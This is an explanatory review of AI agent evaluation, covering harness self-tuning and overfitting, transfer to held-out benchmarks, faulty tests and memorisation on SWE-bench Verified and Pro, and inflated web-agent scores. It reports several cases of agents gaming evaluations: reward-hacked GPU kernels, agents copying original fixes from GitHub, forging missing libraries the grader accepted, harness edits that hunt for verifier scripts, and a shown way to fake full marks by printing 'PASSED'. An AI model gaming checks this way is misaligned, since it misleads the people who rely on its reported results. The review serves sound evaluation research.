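Wang and colleagues measure transfer on all 22 tasks together, including the 12 used for tuning. On that measure, GEPA's agent scored 54.5% after the first phase and the untuned agent scored 56.8%, a difference of one attempt out of 44. On the ten new tasks, the gap is three attempts, which could still easily be chance. Meta Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL on the new tasks, although Wang and colleagues credit RELAI-VCL with the only positive transfer when they summarize their results.

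GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting than its scores. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase and included lessons that named three specific tasks. The lesson for `configure-git-webserver` gives the folder where `hello.html` should probably go, which doesn't help with new tasks such as breaking a cipher or assembling DNA. In the second phase, the prompt grew to 195 lines and the score rose to 32 of 44. By then all 22 tasks were being used for tuning, so no new tasks were left to test whether the improvement was general.

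An edit can also overfit to the benchmark without naming a task. RELAI-VCL added advice to look for test files and verifier scripts near the task, and later added a search of paths beginning with `/tests/`. This could help on any task that has such files, including new Terminal-Bench tasks, but people who ask an agent to fix a server rarely supply a script that checks the result. A held-out set from Terminal-Bench therefore wouldn't reveal the overfitting.

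Wang and colleagues, who work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, think its rule against regressions explains its results. They may be right, but RELAI-VCL was also able to edit more of the harness than the other two, and the experiment didn't test the rule separately.

### Repairing old failures without improving on new tasks

An agent can learn to pass a task it once failed without getting better at others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They tested three ways of learning: saving lessons in a memory, revising a document of skills, and compiling guidance for the harness. Each of ten language models practised on tasks it had already failed three times in a row. After each update, the agent retried the tasks that had led to the update. It also periodically attempted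 a fixed set of held-out tasks, without learning from them.

The held-out sets contained 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 100 customer-service tasks from a corrected version of τ²-Bench, 80 shopping tasks from WebShop, and 27 to 47 tasks for each of four WebArena sites. On the WebArena sites, agents passed between 3.5% and 15.4% of their retries, but most scored no higher on the held-out tasks than they had at the start. One Qwen model passed 11.1% of its retries on the forum site, while its held-out result fell from 15 to 13 of 27 tasks. Some agents did improve, such as another Qwen model that went from 21.6% to 32.2% on WebShop. Extending practice to 800 tasks on ALFWorld didn't produce lasting gains.

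Many of these changes are too small to interpret individually. A third Qwen model dropped from 7 to 2 of the 27 forum tasks, but even if it lost five tasks and gained none, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.06. The overall finding is more convincing because it recurs across several models, benchmarks and ways of learning.

Some agents drew the wrong lesson. In one ALFWorld task, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there to look for the lamp, and ran out of steps. It then saved a note recommending the same exhaustive search as a successful method. Wrong lessons were only part of the problem, though. Zhao and colleagues repeated the evaluation in five setups using only lessons that people had checked and found correct. Agents passed more of their retries in all five, but in four their held-out scores were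 no better than with no lessons.

This was a harsh test, since the agents learned only from failures and never saw the grader's verdict. Showing them the verdict helped a little. Learning from successful attempts helped more, perhaps because a success shows a complete procedure that works. But those attempts came from easier tasks, which the model had solved three times out of three, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of seeing successes from the effect of practicing on easier tasks.

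### Tuning on several benchmarks at once

Requiring edits to an agent's harness to work on many kinds of task should discourage tricks that help with only one. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used this idea to build one harness for five benchmarks, which cover command-line work, simulated phone apps, questions about financial documents, bank customer service and coding. Each of five rounds used 12 new tasks from each benchmark, so the agent attempted every tuning task only once. The same model solved the tasks and edited the harness.

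To further discourage memorisation, Xu told the model that its harness would be run on new tasks and benchmarks, and that memorised solutions would be worthless. Xu also limited the number of added lines, lowering the limit from 500 in the first round to 100 in the last, because in earlier trials the harness had accumulated rules that held only for individual tasks.

The starting harness had 49 lines of code and one tool. On held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks, the average score changed as follows.

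| Model | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 | 1.4 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 | 1.5 to 8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 | −2.0 to 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

Xu also tried the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on five benchmarks that were not used in the tuning. It scored 12.5 points higher on average than the starting harness, but 11.2 of those points came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a large document collection. The starting harness passed every search result to the model in full, and on 65 tasks the text exceeded the model's input limit and ended the attempt. The tuned harness shortened long outputs and answered 57 of those 65 correctly. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero. The tuning had added a basic feature that most hand-built harnesses already have and that was useful wherever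 outputs were long.

Luna's decline came from deleting old messages rather than from overfitting. To save space, it wrote code that removed them, including those in which users had said what they wanted. As tasks took longer, it misjudged the reason for the slowdown and deleted even more. Xu's program allowed this because it accepted any edit that ran without crashing and didn't check whether the edit raised the score.

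Tuning an agent for new tasks can damage its old abilities. Xu continued tuning the Sol harness on another benchmark and mixed in 20 old tasks per round to prevent this. The last edit still made one category of phone-app tasks impossible, and the score on the benchmark containing those tasks fell from 47% to 38%. That round's 20 old tasks included none from the affected category.

Xu didn't tune the same program on one benchmark at a time for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing benchmarks caused the transfer. The line limit, the instructions or the use of new tasks in every round could also have caused it.

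### A worked example with 41 held-out tasks

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce optimiser that keeps many versions of a harness at once. A new version must do better on some tasks without doing much worse on others, and the optimiser tries to merge versions that solve different tasks. It tuned Salesforce's agent Monet on 94 tasks from TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks. Monet's score on the subset used for tuning rose from 50.5% to 100%.

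On 41 held-out tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, the untuned agent passed 25 and the tuned one 28. That is an increase from 61.0% to 68.3%, or 7.3 points. Whether this is more than chance depends on the tasks that only one of the two agents passed. In the most favourable case, the tuned agent passed three that the untuned one failed and lost none. The exact test then gives

*p* = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

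Any other split with a net gain of three tasks gives a higher p-value. Zhang and colleagues report *p* = 0.45, which matches five tasks gained and two lost. With that split, a rough 95% interval for the improvement is −5 to +20 points. On 41 tasks, the smallest gain that could pass the test is six tasks, or 14.6 points. If the true difference is 7.3 points and the agents' outcomes differ on the same share of tasks, an evaluation would need about 240 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

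The result therefore doesn't confirm an improvement on new tasks, but it doesn't rule out a useful one either. Zhang and colleagues call it suggestive. They also report a gain of three tasks with GPT-5.5, from 20 to 23, but this isn't an independent replication because it used the same 41 tasks. The untuned agent's failures also include three infrastructure errors, which alone could account for the difference. The merged harness passed only one more task than the best of the four versions tested alongside it, which is weak support for merging.

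The same optimiser had a much larger effect on WebArena-Infinity, a set of web tasks in ten applications. It tuned Monet on 300 artificial tasks judged by a language model. Monet was then tested on 1,260 real tasks with fixed checks, and rule-breaking attempts counted as failures. Tuning raised its successes from 548 (43.5%) to 1,171 (93.0%), an increase too large to be explained by chance.

That gain started from a low base, because Monet was originally a coding agent. Browser Use, an established browser harness, scored 86.1% with the same model, so the tuned agent led it by about 7 points. The artificial tasks also came from the same ten applications as the real ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gains transfer to new tasks in familiar applications, but it doesn't show how the agent would do in other applications.

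Zhang and colleagues also tested a harness on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified after it had been tuned on Terminal-Bench. It scored 84.2%, which they compared with 80.8% for a different, specialised harness. Without the first harness's score before tuning, the comparison doesn't show how much the tuning contributed.

### Looking for transfer on outside benchmarks

Tasks from the same source may share tools, an answer format and an instruction template as well as a subject, and an agent that has learned these conventions will do better on held-out tasks from that source too. For this reason Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, use their held-out set only to check that training worked, and test for transfer on benchmarks that other people built.

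One experiment changed the weights of a language model instead of its harness. The training set had 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. The model, from the Qwen3.5 family, first learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model. It then practised the tasks and received rewards based largely on the share of requirements it met. On 40 similar held-out tasks, its score rose from four tasks (10.0%) to eleven (27.5%). It also improved on all five outside benchmarks.

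| Outside benchmark | Gain (points) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 9.6 | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 5.8 | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| τ²-Bench | 5.3 | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | 3.5 | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 2.8 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The largest gain is on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that use many software tools. But Toolathlon is also the least independent of the five benchmarks, because the training tasks reused some of its tools and its results had influenced the initial choice of model.

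SWE-Bench Pro is a stricter test, because none of the training tasks involved software engineering. Mehta and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but their scores amount to about 150 of 731 tasks solved before training and 192 after. The evidence for a gain is weakest if the two sets of solved tasks don't overlap. Even then, a split of 192 to 150 has a p-value of about 0.03, and any overlap would make it smaller. This calculation assumes the tasks are independent, but many share a repository. Still, the gain is probably real for this trained model. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three tasks out of 89.

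The trained model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%, and added far fewer lines of code. The habit of checking one's work could plausibly carry over from spreadsheets to software, although the experiment can't prove that it caused the gain. A second and third pass over the same training tasks made performance worse, which is consistent with overfitting. Mehta and colleagues completed only one full training run, so it is unknown how much the transfer would vary between runs.

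### Fast in a test, slower in use

People sometimes test a component in isolation but use it as part of a larger system. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case. Its program, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites the code of an agent whose job is to improve other programs. The agent sees a score while it works on a task, but AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the agent's results also reach a new best on hidden data. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

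The hidden score changed many of these decisions. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the visible score. But because AIDE² repeatedly used the hidden score to choose among rewrites, that score was no longer an unbiased estimate of the final agent's performance. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four other benchmarks. It did better than the original on all four, though one of them, on weather forecasting, had only a single task.

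They then looked at GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip. The agents tried to make each kernel faster in an isolated test on a fixed input. Afterwards the researchers put the kernels into the training code of a language model and two image models, which gave 38 combinations of kernel and training program. They counted a failure if a kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in real training or kept less than half its speedup.

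The original agent failed on 21 of the 38 combinations (55%) and the final agent on 12 (32%). An agent that engineers had developed over two years failed on 39%. The tuning had not included kernel work, so the improvement may reflect a more general change in how the agent works. The improvement would pass the exact test if the final agent failed on no more than four combinations where the original had succeeded. However, many combinations share a training program, so the 38 results aren't independent.

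Srikanth and colleagues call these failures reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised the measured result without achieving the intended one. Some may have a more ordinary cause, since a kernel written for one input size can lose its advantage on another. The failure rate also leaves out kernels that never got faster in isolation, so it would be zero for an agent that improved nothing. Still, more than half of the original agent's speedups didn't carry over to the setting where people would use the kernels, and the isolated benchmark alone would not have shown this.

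### Which conditions favoured transfer

The gains that carried over best came from fixing general weaknesses in how the agent handled long outputs, operated a browser or checked its work before finishing, for example. This helps explain why the largest gains came from starting with a bare harness or an agent built for another purpose, since a mature harness has fewer such weaknesses left. Xu's best harnesses only roughly matched OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which engineers had built. AIDE² is a partial exception, because its final agent clearly beat the engineers' agent on a benchmark of programming contests but was level with it on a benchmark of machine learning research.

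Using many different tasks probably also helps, as does accepting edits based on results the proposer can't read. Xu's program used 300 tasks once each, while GEPA had 200 attempts for just 12 tasks and wrote lessons about individual tasks. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the method that checked each edit on separate validation tasks had steadier held-out scores. However, these comparisons are between whole systems that differ in many other ways.

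The held-out tests of DarwinX on TerminalWorld and of the three optimisers on ten new Terminal-Bench tasks included too few tasks to show whether tuning helped. Adding tasks would fix that, but it wouldn't show whether another tuning run would do as well. Xu repeated the first five rounds three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the final harnesses averaged between 60.2% and 61.0% on the held-out tasks. This suggests that the result is repeatable for that model. Most of the other gains were each measured on only one tuned agent.

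## What happened to the main coding benchmarks?

SWE-bench Verified was the most important leaderboard for coding agents, followed by its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI helped create the first and recommended the second, then gave up on both in 2026, within five months of each other.

### How a merged change becomes a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from code changes that maintainers have already accepted and grades agents with the tests that came with each change. This produces realistic tasks with little effort. But Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) that developers write most of these tests to confirm that one fix works, not to accept every fix that works.

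OpenAI tried to remove the resulting unfair tasks when it built the Verified set in August 2024. According to *UTBoost* (2025), a study of the benchmark's tests, 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers independently reviewing each one. OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks, from 12 Python repositories.

The review did not address contamination, which is hard to avoid when tasks come from a project's public history. The accepted fix is on the project's website, in its release notes and in every later version of the code. A model trained on a recent copy of Django has therefore seen the solutions to many Django tasks, even if its developers removed the benchmark itself from the training data. The research group Epoch AI deletes all repository history after the date of the issue and blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified, so that agents can't look up the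 fix.

### How many Verified tasks are faulty?

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. A second team checked every problem the engineers reported. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

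The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix, as in the Pylint task that requires a function called `get_annotation`. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. For example, one SymPy task describes a single missing root in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The original change fixed three issues with that function, and the tests check all three, so an agent that fixes only the issue described will fail.

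Eight months earlier, Epoch AI's Brand and Denain had estimated that 5–10% of Verified tasks were faulty. Much of the difference from OpenAI's 59.4% arises because OpenAI's figure covers only the 138 tasks it audited. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The full share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed | Found faulty | Share of all 500 |
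|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | 40 of the 85 that none of the top five submissions solved | 14 (35%) | 5–10%, extrapolated |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | about 82 (59.4%) | at least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500, judged by two models | 117 (23%) | 23% |

The most likely reason for the rest of the difference is that six engineers per task notice more faults than two researchers do. The samples don't explain it, because all five of the best submissions had failed Brand and Denain's tasks, so those tasks should have been faulty more often than OpenAI's. Chance doesn't explain it either, since the 95% interval for 14 faulty tasks out of 40 runs from 22% to 50%. Brand and Denain also weren't lenient, because they wanted an upper bound and counted even small mismatches as faults.

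Aggarwal and Hu's estimate covers the whole benchmark but only one kind of fault, tests that reject correct solutions. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and counted the task as faulty only if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Those were clear cases, where all the human reviewers had agreed or other researchers had already repaired the task, so the method probably makes more mistakes on borderline tasks.

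Agents solved flagged tasks less often, with an average of 31% of the top 30 submissions solving a flagged task, compared with 88% for the other tasks. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. This time 61% passed, which would raise a submission's score by as much as 12 points. Some of those patches may not have deserved to pass, because when they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

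### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Weak tests have the opposite effect, because they let wrong patches through. Researchers in automatic program repair have studied this for years and call such a patch "plausible" or "overfitting", according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025). "Overfitting" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in agent evaluation. A patch overfits when it passes a few tests without fixing the bug, which can happen even on a task the agent's developer has never seen.

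Yu, Cao and colleagues measured how often this happens on Verified in *SWE-ABS* (2026). They added tests for code that the original tests didn't reach, then generated patches that looked right but weren't, and wrote more tests to reject those. This strengthened the tests for half the tasks. About 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents then failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

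An earlier study cited in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* found a much smaller effect, with scores overstated by 6.2 points on average. The true figure is uncertain because a new test can be too strict. Brand and Denain warned that tests only the original fix can pass would make a task impossible rather than fairer. Overly strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them by similar amounts, so a submission's overall score may be roughly right even though the grader is wrong about many of its patches. These errors need not cancel equally for every agent, which is why the ranking changes when someone fixes one kind.

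A patch can also overfit to tests the agent can see. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) started with 220 patches that had failed tests written by a language model, and let the model revise each patch using those tests. In one group of 22 repaired patches, 14 (64%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 80%) still failed the benchmark's own hidden tests. Hiding the model-written tests and telling the model only whether its patch had passed didn't solve the problem. Fewer patches then passed the model-written tests, but slightly fewer passed the benchmark's hidden tests too.

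These failures don't inflate a SWE-bench score, because the hidden tests catch them. They matter more to someone who gives an agent a few tests to pass and has no hidden tests to check the result.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its three splits

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Its tasks are larger, with original fixes that average 107 lines across four files (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). No repository supplies more than 100 tasks. People also rewrote each task's description and added a list of requirements, including any function names the tests rely on.

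To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues took the open-source tasks only from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. They expected AI companies to keep such code out of training data for legal reasons. They also bought private code from startups and divided the benchmark into three parts. The scores in the table come from Scale AI's launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025).

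| Split | Tasks | Repositories | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | none published | none published |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private | 14.9% | 17.8% |

Both models did worse on the commercial tasks. GPT-5's drop of 8.4 points is about three standard errors, while Opus 4.1's drop of 5.3 points is just short of statistically significant. Scale AI described the result as evidence that models are less able to solve new problems. It may be, but the commercial code could also be harder. The held-out split would be a better test because it mirrors the public split but comes from different repositories. Deng and colleagues reserved it for this check, but according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, results on the held-out split will not appear on the public leaderboards.

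The gap was still there a year later. Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro* includes a September 2026 copy of the commercial leaderboard, which lists GPT-5.4 at 43.4%, 15.7 points below its public score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on both leaderboards but scored 10 points lower on the commercial one. The same page lists GPT-5 at 14.9% on the commercial set and 41.8% on the public set, but most of that 27-point difference comes from comparing the launch result with a later public run under different settings.

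### From 23% to 80% in eight months

OpenAI reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models explain only part of this. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score at launch, and Scale's leaderboard now gives GPT-5 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Some runs on that leaderboard had a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, while others had 250 turns and no cap. The exact mix of causes is unclear, but changing the settings raised GPT-5's score by 18.5 points, nearly a third of the whole increase. R&D World (2026) also lists 80.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, a figure taken from Anthropic's own report on the model.

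In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30% broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults were tiny. In one task, the description shows a line starting with a single space, but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the description fails.

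If so many tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% needs explaining. Let *b* be the share of broken tasks and *s* the score. The sound tasks can contribute at most 1 − *b*, so the broken ones must contribute at least

*s* − (1 − *b*).

Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so even if Mythos 5 solved every sound task, at least 7.7 points of its score (56 tasks) came from broken ones. If 34.1% are broken, the minimum is 14.4 points (105 tasks). Mythos 5 must therefore have passed at least 28% of the broken tasks under the first estimate and 42% under the second. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, the broken ones contributed 15 to 21 points.

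Some of these passes are due to weak tests, which accept wrong solutions. But weak tests were the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to OpenAI's agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the human panel. Subtracting all of those tasks still leaves at least 26 passes by the review's count and 36 by the panel's. In the remaining tasks, the tests were too strict or the description was incomplete or misleading, so a correct solution could easily have failed.

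An agent might pass such a task by luck or good judgement. If a test accepts only one of two natural ways to order a list, about half of all correct solutions will pass, and an agent that follows the project's conventions may do better. Nearly every top submission solves four of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged in their accuracy check. Agents seem to make the choice the tests require, although the description leaves it open.

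The agent might also know the original solution. OpenAI noticed this possibility on Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Later memory probes showed that every frontier model OpenAI tested had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified, so it failed about 22 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, Mythos 5 passed about 60 of the 82. Either it remembered many of the solutions or the faulty tasks are easier than the reviewers thought. Scores alone can't show which, and OpenAI's evidence of memorised tasks doesn't show how many points memorisation adds.

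Some agents looked up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the original fix word for word from GitHub, a website that hosts code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 points of its original score on the public split. Blocking the network isn't enough, because the public test environments can also contain later versions of the code. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends comparing models only in environments without these later versions, or at least reporting whether they were present.

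### Repairing Pro

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a repaired version of the public split in October 2026. They discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, together 66% of the original tasks, leaving 642. The 66% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 of the repaired tasks the only specific change was to grading files, such as the script that runs the tests. If those 223 aren't counted as changed, the share is 35%, close to what OpenAI's human reviewers found.

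Engineers repairing a task could add missing requirements to its description, but they could not change a test to match the description. If the fault was in the tests, they normally discarded the task. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve each repaired task from the new description alone.

The new version also grades each patch in a clean copy of the environment. The old grader ran in the same environment the agent had just used, and Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks without editing any code by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". Some real agents came close to this. When they couldn't download a software library, they forged one outside their patch, and the old grader accepted it. These forgeries fail under the new grader.

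After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and the weakest system tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Flaws in the benchmark had therefore caused many of the earlier failures. In one task, the hidden test required an application called "Sample.app" to appear as "Sample", but the task description didn't include this requirement. No agent passed the original task. After the engineers added the requirement to the description, all five systems tested on the new version solved it.

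Scores this high make it hard to compare the best models. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are only two tasks apart. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 tasks and Opus 5 failed four, which is a significant difference by the exact test, but the two ran in different harnesses. Dan and colleagues also offer a set of 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. With so few tasks, two agents must differ by at least 12 points for the difference to be significant, and the top four are closer together than that.

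The repairs can't remove what models have already learned. All the original fixes were public before the companies trained these models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol prevents an agent from looking up a solution but not from remembering it. A score of 99.4% shows that the tasks are solvable and that the grader accepts the solutions, but not that an agent would do as well on similar tasks from a private codebase.

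### What the leading labs report now

The companies had already acknowledged the problem in footnotes, and *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) collects examples. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to its SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. Both companies published the scores anyway, and Anthropic was still reporting Verified scores in June, four months after OpenAI had urged others to stop.

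By autumn, launch tables had shifted to other coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, reports Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, FrontierCode 1.1, a combined index from the company Artificial Analysis and an internal set of database migration tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, lists FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 under coding. Neither table includes a SWE-bench score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* also lists DeepSWE v1.1.

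Outsiders can examine some of these benchmarks better than others. Terminal-Bench's tasks are public, which is how one agent could download a solution. Outside researchers ran DeepSWE with their own harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, so they must have had its tasks. FrontierCode belongs to Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, and the two launch pages give FrontierCode scores but show no tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the database migration tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9%.

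The new benchmarks also reintroduce the small-sample problem. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to Vellum, so with one attempt per task, a gap between two models must be at least 5.3 points to be statistically significant. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score between 72.7% and 74.1%, a range of less than two tasks.

Version changes also make scores hard to compare over time. In June, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In OpenAI's September table, the same model scored 53.5% on one part of FrontierCode 1.1 and 64.9% on another. A reader who saw only the benchmark's name might think the model had become much better.

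### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes a simple rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- any details that the tests require but the descriptions don't mention
- what the organisers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

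The rule would apply equally to companies' internal benchmarks. Ganhotra's examples include OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI did not disclose what the tasks were or how it had checked them, and it gave no results for other companies' models.

For SWE-Bench Pro, the second score would show how much the broken tasks contributed to the 80.3%. OpenAI published its overall finding but not its verdict on each task, so readers can only estimate a minimum. With a list of the broken tasks and the model's result on each one, anyone could calculate the exact figure. They could also see whether the model passed mostly tasks with weak tests, which would point to lax grading, or tasks with unstated requirements, which would make memorisation more likely.

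Publishing the unstated requirements carries a risk, because a developer could copy them into a harness. This hardly matters for public benchmarks, since developers can already read the tests. The organiser of a private benchmark could give the list to an outside auditor and publish only the totals. The amount of work is manageable. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours, or about 50 working days in total, reviewing a benchmark that companies had been using for a year to sell their models.

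## Why did web agents do worse on new tasks than on established benchmarks?

In 2024 the top agent on WebArena was STeP, which completed 35.8% of the benchmark's 812 tasks. The best agent in the original WebArena paper completed less than half as many, and the next-best agent in 2024 trailed STeP by more than ten percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this lead to STeP's policies, the fixed procedures its developers wrote for WebArena's tasks.

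### A rule for one forum

STeP's policy for opening a user's profile adds `/user/` and the username to the forum's base address, so it would look for `alice` at `forum.example/user/alice`. If the forum's owners moved all profiles to `forum.example/members/`, the policy would request a page that no longer existed on every task that needed a profile. An agent that clicked the name on one of Alice's posts would still reach the profile, because the site updates its own links.

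Kapoor and colleagues add that an agent may call its policies dozens of times in one task, so even a small chance of failure on each call adds up. If each of 24 calls independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that all 24 succeed is 0.98²⁴ ≈ 62%.

Real websites change a lot. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection recorded on real sites, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated reference solution.

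STeP's developers had in mind a fixed set of tasks known in advance, for which such changes matter less. A company that automates the same few chores in its own software might want an agent like this, and could correct an address when it changed.

Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to do far worse on unfamiliar sites but didn't test this. They did find mistakes in its evaluation. The developers left out eight tasks, which could have added at most 0.4 points to its score, and marked some failed tasks as passed. The forum's limit on how often an agent can post lowered scores, because it makes posting tasks fail when they run one after another.

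Newer agents can learn about a site without hand-written rules. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes an agent that explores all of a benchmark's websites before it attempts any tasks. The agent could explore again after a redesign, so this approach is less fragile than storing an address. Its score still measures performance on sites it has already explored.

Knowing how to navigate a site may also help agents less than one would expect. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 written directions for most of the 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena. For a question about best-selling products, the directions named the menu to open and the dates to enter. With up to 25 actions per task, the agent solved 20 tasks only with the directions and 14 only without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

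### Six agents on 136 live websites

By early 2025, several developers were reporting scores close to 90% on WebVoyager, which covers 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues suspected that these scores overstated what the agents could do. They built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and tested six agents on it. At least two people judged each attempt.

Operator, OpenAI's web agent, did best with 61.3%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 with 56.3%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%. The table compares three of the agents' scores with those their developers had reported on WebVoyager. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) collected the reported scores in *Emergence WebVoyager*. The last column covers the 83 tasks that took a person at most five steps. That column's figures for Agent-E and Browser Use come from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that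 gathers published scores.

| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported | Online-Mind2Web | Online-Mind2Web, easy tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 55.4% |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 83.1% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 49.4% |

SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, was one of the agents that scored about 30%. Xue and colleagues were surprised that most of the later agents did no better. SeeAct may have had an advantage, because its developers had already tried it on live Mind2Web tasks, and 225 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web come from Mind2Web or a benchmark derived from it, some of them rewritten. Most of the tasks were therefore already known in the field, although they were new to WebVoyager's users.

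### Four differences between the tests

WebVoyager's tasks are easier, which could explain Operator's entire drop in score. Operator's score on the easy tasks of Online-Mind2Web was 83.1%, and the 95% interval of 74% to 90% includes its 87% on WebVoyager. Difficulty can't explain the other two drops in the table. Browser Use completed 55.4% of the easy tasks, 34 points below its WebVoyager score.

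*OpenWebRL* (2026) gives some further evidence on task difficulty. One Qwen model averaged 8.0 steps per task on WebVoyager and 11.5 on Online-Mind2Web, where it also succeeded less often. These averages include failed attempts, which tend to be longer, so the extra steps partly reflect the lower success rate.

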